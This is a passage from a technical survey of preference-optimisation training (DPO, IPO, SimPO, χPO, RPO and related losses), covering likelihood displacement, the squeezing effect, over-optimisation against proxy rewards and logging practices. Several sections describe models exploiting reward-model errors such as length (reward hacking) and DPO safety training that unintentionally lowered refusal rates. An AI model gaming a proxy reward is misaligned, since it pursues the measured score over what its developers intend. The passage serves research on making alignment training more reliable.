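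Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the longer gradient, so both answers usually become less likely. This happened when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. Losses with an explicit term for raising the chosen answer's probability did raise it, as the formulas predict, because that term gives g_c more weight.

The inner product of the two answers' gradients tends to be large when the answers share words. To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers ended in the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The two gradients pointed in opposite directions at the word that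 differed, but were almost identical at some of the shared words.

One proposed remedy is to divide each answer's gradient by the gradient's norm before subtracting one from the other. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to a non-negative amount, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and the rejected answer's changes in proportion to the cosine minus 1. This removes the problem for a single pair and a small step, but it requires computing the two gradients separately.

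### Where the lost probability goes

If the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement benign when the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by running DPO on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a given statement.

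Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.96 to as low as 0.27. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "Yes" with a space before it. Training the same model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely.

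This happens because of how a model scores words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and each possible next token has its own list. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Suppose each list had only one number: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference is then +1, and moving the hidden state by +1 changes the scores by +1, −1 and −2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and training changes the tokens' lists too, but subtracting one word's list from that of a similar word can still cancel the meaning they share.

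For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score for each pair:

S_c · S_r − |S_c|²,

where S_c is the sum of the hidden states across the chosen answer and S_r is the same sum for the rejected one. This resembles the gradient-entanglement condition with hidden states in place of gradients, and a high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less likely. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data.

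Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, though it rose in groups with low scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the fall. The raw CHES score tends to be higher for pairs with a short rejected answer, so they adjusted it for length before using it to select data.

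Their refusal experiment shows how harmful displacement can be. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two answers to each request. If only one answer was a refusal, they labelled it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. They then used DPO to train each model solely to refuse. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

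More than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals that, like "No" and "Never", meant nearly the same thing, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate, as did keeping up to 15%, but the rate fell again when more pairs were kept. A simpler precaution is to have each safety pair contrast a refusal with an answer that complies.

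### Why pushing down an unlikely answer favours the likeliest one

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a different way that good answers lose probability, called the squeezing effect. It occurs when training lowers the probability of an answer that already has low probability under the model.

Suppose four answers have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, each with its own score, and training lowers the probability of the last. The gradient lowers that answer's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer gets by far the largest increase. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the log-probabilities change by +0.17, −0.33, −0.44 and −1.52 times the step size. The second and third answers become less likely even though training targeted only the fourth.

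The result is different if the rejected answer is common. If its probability is 0.50 and the other two answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, pushing it down raises their log-probabilities by 0.42 and 0.32 times the step size, respectively. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected answer is rare and the model already strongly favours one answer, as fine-tuned models often do. Ren and Sutherland observed that a longer SFT stage before DPO made the decline steeper.

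This calculation leaves out the push on the chosen answer. For one-word answers with separate scores, the two pushes cancel exactly in the score of every other answer, and squeezing disappears. In longer answers, the pushes apply after different preceding words, so they no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing is more complicated in real training, so the main evidence for it comes from their experiments.

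They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with DPO on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probabilities of many other answers, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these probabilities fell. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, even faster than that of the chosen answers had risen during SFT. These tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the concentration of probability on them may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

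As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, to make the rejected ones less unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for models that also take images. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks low but whose gradients DPO often fails to shrink enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* instead attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that accounts for this curvature.

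### Where the explanations disagree

Yuan and colleagues prove that for one-word answers, training raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. This does not hold in general, since Razin and colleagues saw the chosen word's probability drop by at least 0.21 in every one-word setting. The theorem assumes that the hidden states stay fixed and that the model starts with its probability spread over several words. In Razin's experiments, training could change the hidden states, and the chosen word's probability usually started above 0.8, with little room to rise. The GPT-2 test used many tweets, some positive and some negative, so shifting every hidden state in the same direction wouldn't have helped.

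The accounts also differ on what makes a pair risky. Counting shared words identified risky pairs in Yuan's sentiment data, where the two answers are nearly identical. It failed on UltraFeedback, where similarity of meaning and length probably matter more than exact wording. The CHES score is the better screen because it uses the model's representation of each answer.

The squeezing effect suggests that pairs sampled from the current model should be safer, since the model doesn't assign very low probabilities to its own answers. The refusal experiment used such pairs and still failed badly. Sampling this way may reduce squeezing, but it also tends to produce two similar answers, which is the condition for the kind of displacement Razin and colleagues describe.

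Findings also differ on where the lost probability goes. It can go to the most likely answer, as in squeezing, or to words of opposite meaning. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in runs that collapsed onto a single token, the original model had typically given that token a log-probability 17 to 39 nats below those of its preferred tokens. Tracking only the most likely answer, or only a list of known bad answers, would therefore miss some failures.

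### Over-optimisation without a reward model

These explanations concern individual pairs and steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* was the first to systematically measure over-optimisation across whole training runs without a separate reward model. Its team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed margin and penalises any overshoot, while SLiC stops widening the margin once it reaches a set size. The team tried each loss at seven values of β, which led to different amounts of KL divergence, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

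Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a large divergence budget peaked after only 25% of the data, so limiting training to one pass over the data does not prevent the decline. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model, and its win rate started to fall almost immediately. IPO generally produced less KL divergence than the other losses at the same β, and the 6.9B model trained with it showed little or no decline.

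Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Gao's best-of-n formula is a quadratic in √KL, and a curve of that shape fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall governed by √KL, but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

As with reward models, length is the best-known feature that direct losses exploit. In the team's measurements, length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit reward when the model was small or the divergence budget was tight. This suggests that a model relies on simple features first when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference model.

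Adding a length penalty to DPO at 2.8B didn't stop over-optimisation. The win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the decline may even have been steeper than without the penalty. At low KL divergence, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the ordinary one. A length penalty is a reasonable way to control verbosity, but the model can exploit other features instead.

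The same work explains why chosen answers can become less likely even when training is going well. The reference model has often been through SFT on those answers, so they resemble samples from it. The average of log(π / π_ref) over the reference model's samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative once the policy has moved. Some decline is therefore unavoidable if the model is to change at all. In the experiments, the win rate first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, then worsened as their likelihood fell further.

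### Displacement in group-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some answers, so it can have the same problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this with GRPO on mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled eight answers, made a single update from the original parameters and measured how the correct answers' log-probability changed. On many problems it barely rose, and on some it fell.

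Removing the push against wrong answers usually let the correct ones gain much more probability. The problems with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token in such an answer equally, including the reasoning it shares with correct answers. The penalty on each wrong answer is also heaviest on problems the model usually solves. At a 90% success rate, GRPO's rescaling gives each wrong answer a weight of 3 and each correct answer a weight of 0.33.

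Dropping the penalty altogether lowered the average score of a 1.5B model by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO, even though it made correct answers more likely during training. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty only on tokens whose hidden states resemble those in correct answers, which improved results in models from 0.5B to 3B parameters. They tested only problems with checkable answers, so they didn't measure how large the effect is with a learned reward.

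### Losses designed to resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the shape of the KL penalty. Let t be an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. KL divergence is the average of t log t over the reference model's answers. For a single answer, t log t is smallest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the two models agree. When the penalty covers all answers, lowering the probability of some means raising the probability of others, and the average is still smallest when the two models match.

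Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises only changes to the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best policy for that objective gives every labelled answer, chosen or rejected, at most 37% of its probability under the reference model. Such an outside answer is likely to exist when each prompt has only two labelled answers.

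The SquaredPO loss replaces t log t with (log t)² / 2, which is smallest at t = 1, where t is an answer's current probability divided by its original probability. The result looks like DPO with β divided by t for each answer, so if a chosen answer has lost half its probability, its β doubles. The chosen answer's term in the margin is proportional to (log t) / t, which peaks at t = e. The loss therefore does not reward making a chosen answer more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was.

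They trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries and compared it with its starting point after one, two and four passes over the data:

| Loss | One pass | Two passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO, an earlier loss with a stronger penalty | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the starting model. The experiment used standard DPO settings, so tuning them for SquaredPO might help. Chosen answers still became less likely under SquaredPO, but less so than under DPO. Of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. A chosen answer that becomes less likely early in a DPO run is therefore unlikely to recover. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is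 necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, act directly on the cause of squeezing by weakening the push on rejected answers that are already unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate

g = σ(50(s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. Training treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient. At s = 0.20 the gate is 0.99 and the loss is almost ordinary DPO. At s = 0.10 it is 0.5, and at s = 0.02 only 0.02. The gate also keeps the effective margin smaller, so the loss takes longer to flatten and continues to push the chosen answer up.

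Results for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data show how little the margin reveals. The table gives changes in log-probability since the end of SFT:

| Training | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

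DPO had a far larger margin than gated DPO and suppressed everything else much more. IPO and gated DPO had the same margin but affected unrelated answers very differently. Ren and Sutherland's remedy of running SFT on both answers barely helped here, so its effect may depend on the model and settings.

Gating raised the chosen answers' probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The problem it solves varies in severity. Ordinary DPO lowered the chosen answers by only 0.06 in a 7B Llama model on the same data. There is little evidence that gating improves the answers themselves. Two GPT judges preferred the gated models in 52 to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons covered only 30 prompts, and the work includes no human ratings or safety tests.

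### When ranking is nearly perfect and the text is unusable

*ECHO* reports the most extreme gap between margin and quality. Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to rank four answers about driving situations, scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token. On 600 unseen lists of answers, the model ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time, but almost every answer it wrote was just the token "textt" repeated. Of 17 pretrained models, 14 collapsed in a similar way within six times the normal training length.

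They traced the collapse to a shift that training adds to the hidden states at every position, for both chosen and rejected answers. In four collapsed runs, this shift lowered both answers' scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3. The loss depends only on the margin, so it does little to limit the shift. Adding the same shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size didn't.

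A preference loss widens the gap between good and bad answers until its gradient becomes negligible. Li and colleagues calculate that this happens at a gap of about 5/β per token if the loss averages log-probabilities over the answer, and 5/β divided by the answer's length if it sums them. Their ranking loss, with β = 0.12, keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 42 nats per token. SimPO, a popular loss that averages log-probabilities and needs no reference model, stops at 2.4, and ordinary DPO stops at about 0.3.

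On UltraFeedback, DPO did not collapse even with three times the normal training, and a reward model scored the DPO model's answers higher than the pretrained model's about two thirds of the time. SimPO, also starting from pretrained models, won 3% to 13% of such comparisons. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss didn't prevent the collapse, so DPO seems to avoid it because its target margin is small.

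This matters for one-stage runs because they also start from a pretrained model. By the same calculation, ORPO's alignment term would stop at a gap of at most about 5 nats per token, which is higher than SimPO's. Li and colleagues didn't test ORPO, and its imitation term makes the comparison inexact, but a one-stage run that uses it should include checks for this kind of collapse. Starting SimPO from an SFT model was safer, but training for longer still made its answers worse. They beat the SFT model's 63 to 65% of the time after normal training and 33 to 34% after three times as much.

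### What to log

The loss, the margin and the share of pairs ranked correctly all measure the same comparison, so agreement between them does not show that the model's answers are good. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, neither the loss nor ranking accuracy predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Across 17 Llama 2 runs in *ECHO*, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to give worse answers, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and win rate as judged by one reward model.

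A more useful log records the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, on held-out pairs. It should also track a fixed set of answers that the run never trains on. Including rephrased good answers and good answers from other sources shows whether the model is losing useful language. For safety training, the set should also include answers that comply with dangerous requests. Squeezing can be detected by tracking the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answers, as Ren and Sutherland did.

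| What the curves show | Likely explanation and next check |
|---|---|
| Chosen answers rise, rejected answers fall, other good answers hold steady | The intended effect |
| Chosen and rejected answers both fall, other good answers hold steady | Often harmless drift; confirm with a judge |
| Chosen and rejected answers both fall, the likeliest tokens rise quickly | Squeezing; check for repetition |
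| Chosen and rejected answers both fall, and no tracked answer rises | Probability has gone somewhere unmeasured; read samples |
| Chosen and rejected answers both rise | Entanglement; dangerous if the rejected answers are harmful |

Probability can move to answers outside any tracked list, so the log also needs to include text the model has written. Refusal rate, answer length and repetition are easy to count. Repetition counts miss strings of unrelated words, which SimPO produced in some runs, but scoring the samples with the starting model detects them. In the SimPO run that began from SFT, the starting model's average negative log-probability per token on the new samples rose from 1.35 to 3.86 as quality fell. The share of probability that remains on the starting model's ten most likely tokens is also useful, and it correlated with the two reward models' win rates at 0.74 and 0.87.

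A developer with access to hidden states can also measure their average shift since the start of training and list the tokens that this shift favours most. In seven of nine models, the token that later took over was among the top eight before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this by analysing finished runs, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms the check would raise during training.

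In a one-stage run, the imitation term raises the chosen answers' probability early in training, which can hide displacement. The imitation-only run (λ = 0) suggested earlier for measuring drift also serves as a baseline for detecting this. If the chosen answers' probability rises more slowly with the preference term than without it, that term is pushing the probability down, even if it never falls.

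## Adding terms that limit over-optimisation

Logs show damage only after it has begun, so a designer can also add terms to the objective that give harmful changes a lower score. Each term relies on an assumption about how the reward goes wrong, and can fail when that assumption is false.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty acts much like early stopping, and how well it protects the true reward depends on the errors in the proxy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study the case where the error is heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value u falls more slowly than any exponential as u grows, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

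If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there is provably a policy with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. One such policy raises the total probability of all answers with a proxy reward above u to c/u, so that they contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/u times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than u, so the divergence shrinks to zero as u increases.

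Suppose the proxy reward exceeds u with probability 1/u³, for every u above 1:

| Threshold u | Probability above u, reference model | Probability above u, new policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.002 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

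If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the last policy changes the average true reward by at most 0.00001. With a normally distributed proxy, however, raising the average proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 1.1 nats. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart, although the term means only that the gain in true reward vanishes.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward do no such harm. The best policy under the standard objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(true/β) × exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect how the true reward is distributed. The policy then has the same average true reward as one trained on the true reward itself with the same β, and lowering β keeps improving it. (The tails must be light enough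 for the averages of these factors to be finite.)

The available evidence suggests that reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and add about 13 nats of KL divergence, because the sequence is so improbable. Light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors, and a stronger search might find worse sequences.

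Independence is the weaker assumption, and the declines that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that errors depend on quality. A reward model can be right on average at every level of quality and still mislead. Suppose it makes large random errors on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean, and none on the others. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting more strongly for high scores still yields mostly middling answers.

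A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. With the sigmoid reward that Fu and colleagues tested, for example, no single answer can score above 1. The bound has to apply to each answer, because applying a sigmoid to the average reward still allows the failure. Bounding also has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent whose profits depend on a few huge gains and losses.

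The strength of the penalty, β, needs tuning for each task. In their staged DPO runs, Gorbatovski and colleagues got the best results with β = 0.05 for a 3B model summarising Reddit posts and β = 0.003 for an 8B model following general instructions. A default of 0.1 would have given worse results in both cases.

### Penalties that grow faster for rare answers

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL divergence restrains the policy too weakly, and they add chi-squared divergence to it. As before, t is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. KL divergence is the average of t log t over the reference model's answers, while chi-squared divergence is the average of (t − 1)² over the same answers.

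The square heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, then t = 1,000, and the answer contributes 0.007 to the KL divergence but about 1 to the chi-squared divergence. Doubling a common answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 contributes 0.55 to the KL divergence and 0.4 to the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared column rises a millionfold while the KL column falls towards zero.

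This gives a guarantee that KL divergence can't. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under the policy differs from the average error under the reference model by at most

(standard deviation of the error under the reference model) × √(chi-squared divergence).

The bound requires only a finite variance, not independence or light tails. A designer can estimate that variance by having a better judge score the reference model's answers.

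The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log t with t + log t:

L_χPO = −log σ( β(t_chosen + log t_chosen) − β(t_rejected + log t_rejected) ),

and clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. Under DPO, an answer needs a reward advantage of 6.9β over an unchanged answer to become 1,000 times as likely. Under χPO it needs about 1,006β. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

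Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, point out that this guarantee assumes preference pairs sampled from the initial model. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B, when the pairs came from the initial model, χPO scored 42.1% and 44.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with two sets of prompts, and DPO scored 40.9% and 44.2%. When the pairs came from other models, χPO fell to 11.1% and 13.2%, while DPO fell less, to 18.5% and 22.5%. Good answers from another model may be very unlikely under the reference model, and the chi-squared term makes such answers hard to learn.

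This problem is extreme in a one-stage run. If the reference is the pretrained model, nearly every proper reply is rare under it, so a strong chi-squared penalty would discourage the replies that training is meant to produce.

Staying close to the reference model also gives little protection against unlucky labels. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three possible answers in which most pairs involve good answers, but a poor answer appears once and happens to win. DPO has no mechanism for discounting that label. With at least 9.9% probability, DPO, IPO, SimPO and, for small β, χPO end up more than 0.15 below the best available policy on a scale from 0 to 1, however large the dataset. In the 2024 version of their paper, Rashidinejad and Tian conclude that keeping a divergence small isn't enough to prevent this. In the version published in 2025, they limit that conclusion to KL divergence.

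### Deriving an imitation term from pessimism

Adding an SFT loss to DPO looks like a practical patch, but Liu and colleagues derive it from a principle. Many reward functions fit a given set of pairs about equally well, and they may disagree wildly about answers outside the data. A cautious designer would judge each policy by the least favourable of them. Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) does so by giving a policy π the score

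min over r of { η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L_pairs(r) }.

L_pairs(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function r on the preference pairs, which rules out rewards that badly contradict the labels. E_π[r] is the policy's average reward, and E_base[r] is the average reward of a set of baseline answers, which is needed because the pairs determine only differences in reward. The setting η controls the weight given to pessimism relative to fitting the data. An answer outside the data can receive a low reward without hurting the fit, so a policy that relies on such answers gets a low score.

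The goal is to find the policy with the highest score, where each policy's score is a minimum over reward functions. Finding the worst reward function for every candidate policy would be impractical. Liu and colleagues prove that maximising over policies first and then minimising over rewards leads to the same policy. Their proof requires the set of reward functions to be compact and to satisfy a convexity condition, which holds for rewards that are linear in fixed features.

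After the swap, the inner problem is the standard objective for a fixed reward, whose best policy π_r attains the value β log Z(x). What remains is to minimise

η · E_base[ β log Z(x) − r(x, y) ] + L_pairs(r).

As in the derivation of DPO, r = β log(π_r / π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this makes the two Z terms in the bracket cancel, leaving −β log(π_r / π_ref). The same substitution turns L_pairs into the DPO loss. Since π_ref is fixed, dropping it changes nothing, and the result is

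L_RPO = L_DPO + ηβ · E_base[ −log π(y | x) ].

If the baseline is the chosen answers, the second term is the ordinary SFT loss. In the three-answer example from the previous section, this term rules out the policies that moved probability to the unlabelled answer c. The equivalence holds for exact solutions, but a network trained by gradient descent may not reach one.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover a good policy. For a candidate reward r, let Δ be the true difference in reward between two answers minus the difference that r assigns. The coverage coefficient for a target policy π is

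C = max over r of E[Δ between answers from π and baseline answers] / √( E[Δ² on the data's pairs] ),

or zero if that is negative. The condition is that C is finite, so a reward function that is accurate on the data's pairs can't be badly wrong about π. The data have to cover only the policy that RPO is meant to match, not every policy.

Given this condition, RPO falls short of π by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. The bound includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor exceeds 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem gives a rate of improvement but can't predict the quality of an actual run. The theorem also sets η and β in proportion to 1/√N, so the weight on imitation, ηβ, shrinks like 1/N. The theory therefore supports a small imitation term that shrinks as the data grow.

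### How imitation changes the training step

β and η affect training differently. With g_c and g_r again as the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers, one pair's DPO step is proportional to

β · s · (g_c − g_r),

where s is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ranking. Changing β rescales this step but leaves its direction alone. (Across a batch, β can still shift weight from some pairs to others.) The imitation term adds ηβ · g_c, so the combined step is

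β · s · ( (1 + η/s) · g_c − g_r ).

The extra weight on g_c changes the direction. At the start of training, s = 0.5, so η = 0.005 strengthens the push on the chosen answer by only 1%. Once the model ranks the pair correctly with 99.5% confidence, s is 0.005, and the same η doubles the push on the chosen answer relative to the push on the rejected one.

In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the chosen answer lost 0.6 units of log-probability per step. The imitation term reverses that loss when η/s exceeds 0.6, which for η = 0.005 means s below about 0.8%. A small imitation term therefore barely affects early preference learning. It acts mainly on pairs that the model has already learned to rank, where widening the margin further helps least.

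Liu and colleagues added the term to the training recipes of two public chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr beta and Zephyr Gemma. For both, the chosen answers kept a clearly higher probability than under DPO. The gains in quality were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2, with scores corrected for length, Zephyr beta scored 23.3% with RPO and 21.2% with DPO, and Zephyr Gemma scored 15.5% with RPO and 15.4% with DPO. On 150 held-out prompts for each model, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for Zephyr beta and 54% for Zephyr Gemma. With so few prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is conclusive by itself.

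### When imitation lowers quality

Other experiments found that imitation did harm, including the ORPO runs in which dropping the SFT term after an SFT stage raised the win rate sharply. Rashidinejad and Tian also compared DPO with and without an SFT term. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with prompts from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback:

| Loss | Other models' pairs, HelpSteer2 | Other models' pairs, UltraFeedback | Own pairs, HelpSteer2 | Own pairs, UltraFeedback |
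|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO + SFT | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

The SFT term lowered DPO's score in three of the four settings, though only one of those drops was larger than about a point.

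Learning rate can't fully explain why adding the SFT term lowered scores. ORPO with its SFT term did best at 10⁻⁶, the highest learning rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried for runs after SFT, so a higher one might have helped. But ASFT with its SFT term did best at 7 × 10⁻⁷, in the middle of the range, and still scored lower than ASFT without the term.

Data probably matters more. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same chosen answers in the SFT stage and in the SFT term, so the model had little left to learn from the term. The SFT stage for the Zephyr models used other datasets, so the chosen answers were new to them. But new answers don't always make imitation useful. In the second column of the table, the SFT stage also used a different dataset, and the SFT term still lowered the score by 3.4 points.

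**Weight** fits the results best. With η = 0.005, imitation in RPO starts at 1% of the strength of DPO's push on the chosen answer. (A table of settings lists 0.01 and 0.05 under "eta", which would make it 2% or 10%.) ORPO gives imitation a weight of 1. In the earlier worked example, this exceeds the alignment term's push on the chosen answer even at λ = 1. Rashidinejad and Tian write the DPO + SFT loss with a weight of 1 on imitation, while DPO's push starts at β/2. If their experiments used that weight, imitation would have outweighed DPO's push there too.

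These comparisons change several things at once, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A designer can test it by starting from one SFT model and trying η at 0, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Repeating the test with demonstrations that the model hasn't been trained on would separate the effect of the weight from the effect of the data. For a one-stage run, the RPO results suggest reducing the imitation term to a few percent of the preference term's strength once the model can answer, instead of removing it.

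The POWER loss provides some evidence that imitation can help. It resembles SimPO with an added SFT term, and it beat SimPO in three of the four settings. But it also replaces SimPO's fixed margin with one that depends on the lengths of the answers, so the improvement may not come entirely from imitation. In the example with one lucky label, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER finds the best policy once η exceeds about 4.7/(N − 4.7), which is 0.005 for 1,000 pairs. Such a small imitation term is enough because it counts how often each answer wins, so the many wins of good answers outweigh a single lucky win.

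In the opposite case, a good answer appears rarely in the data and loses a comparison by chance. Training then lowers its probability, and imitating the winner doesn't restore it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, with or without an SFT term, and POWER can both damage a good initial model in this way.

Their remedy, dynamic labels, starts each preference label at 1 and gradually moves it towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the model. When two answers are compared often, the model learns the preference before the label has moved far, but when they are compared rarely, the label moves first and the model stays near its starting point. The combination scored highest of 15 methods in all four settings, in a comparison run by its developers. The theory is based on how often the same two answers are compared, but repeat comparisons are uncommon in language data, so the protection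 in practice presumably depends on similar pairs affecting the same parameters.

### Lowering the score of uncertain answers

When training uses a separate reward model, the designer can reduce the scores that seem least trustworthy. One way is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one 0.2, 2.5 and 3.0. The average favours the strange answer, but the lowest score favours the ordinary one.

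This works only when the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from labels that favoured long answers, they might score a long, empty answer at 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, and it would win under either rule. Disagreement among the models does not measure an error they all share. If half of each model's error variance comes from a shared mistake, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%.

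*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Using different pretrained models or different groups of labellers should reduce the overlap in members' errors more than changing the random seed does. Each extra member adds a model to train and another score to compute for every answer.

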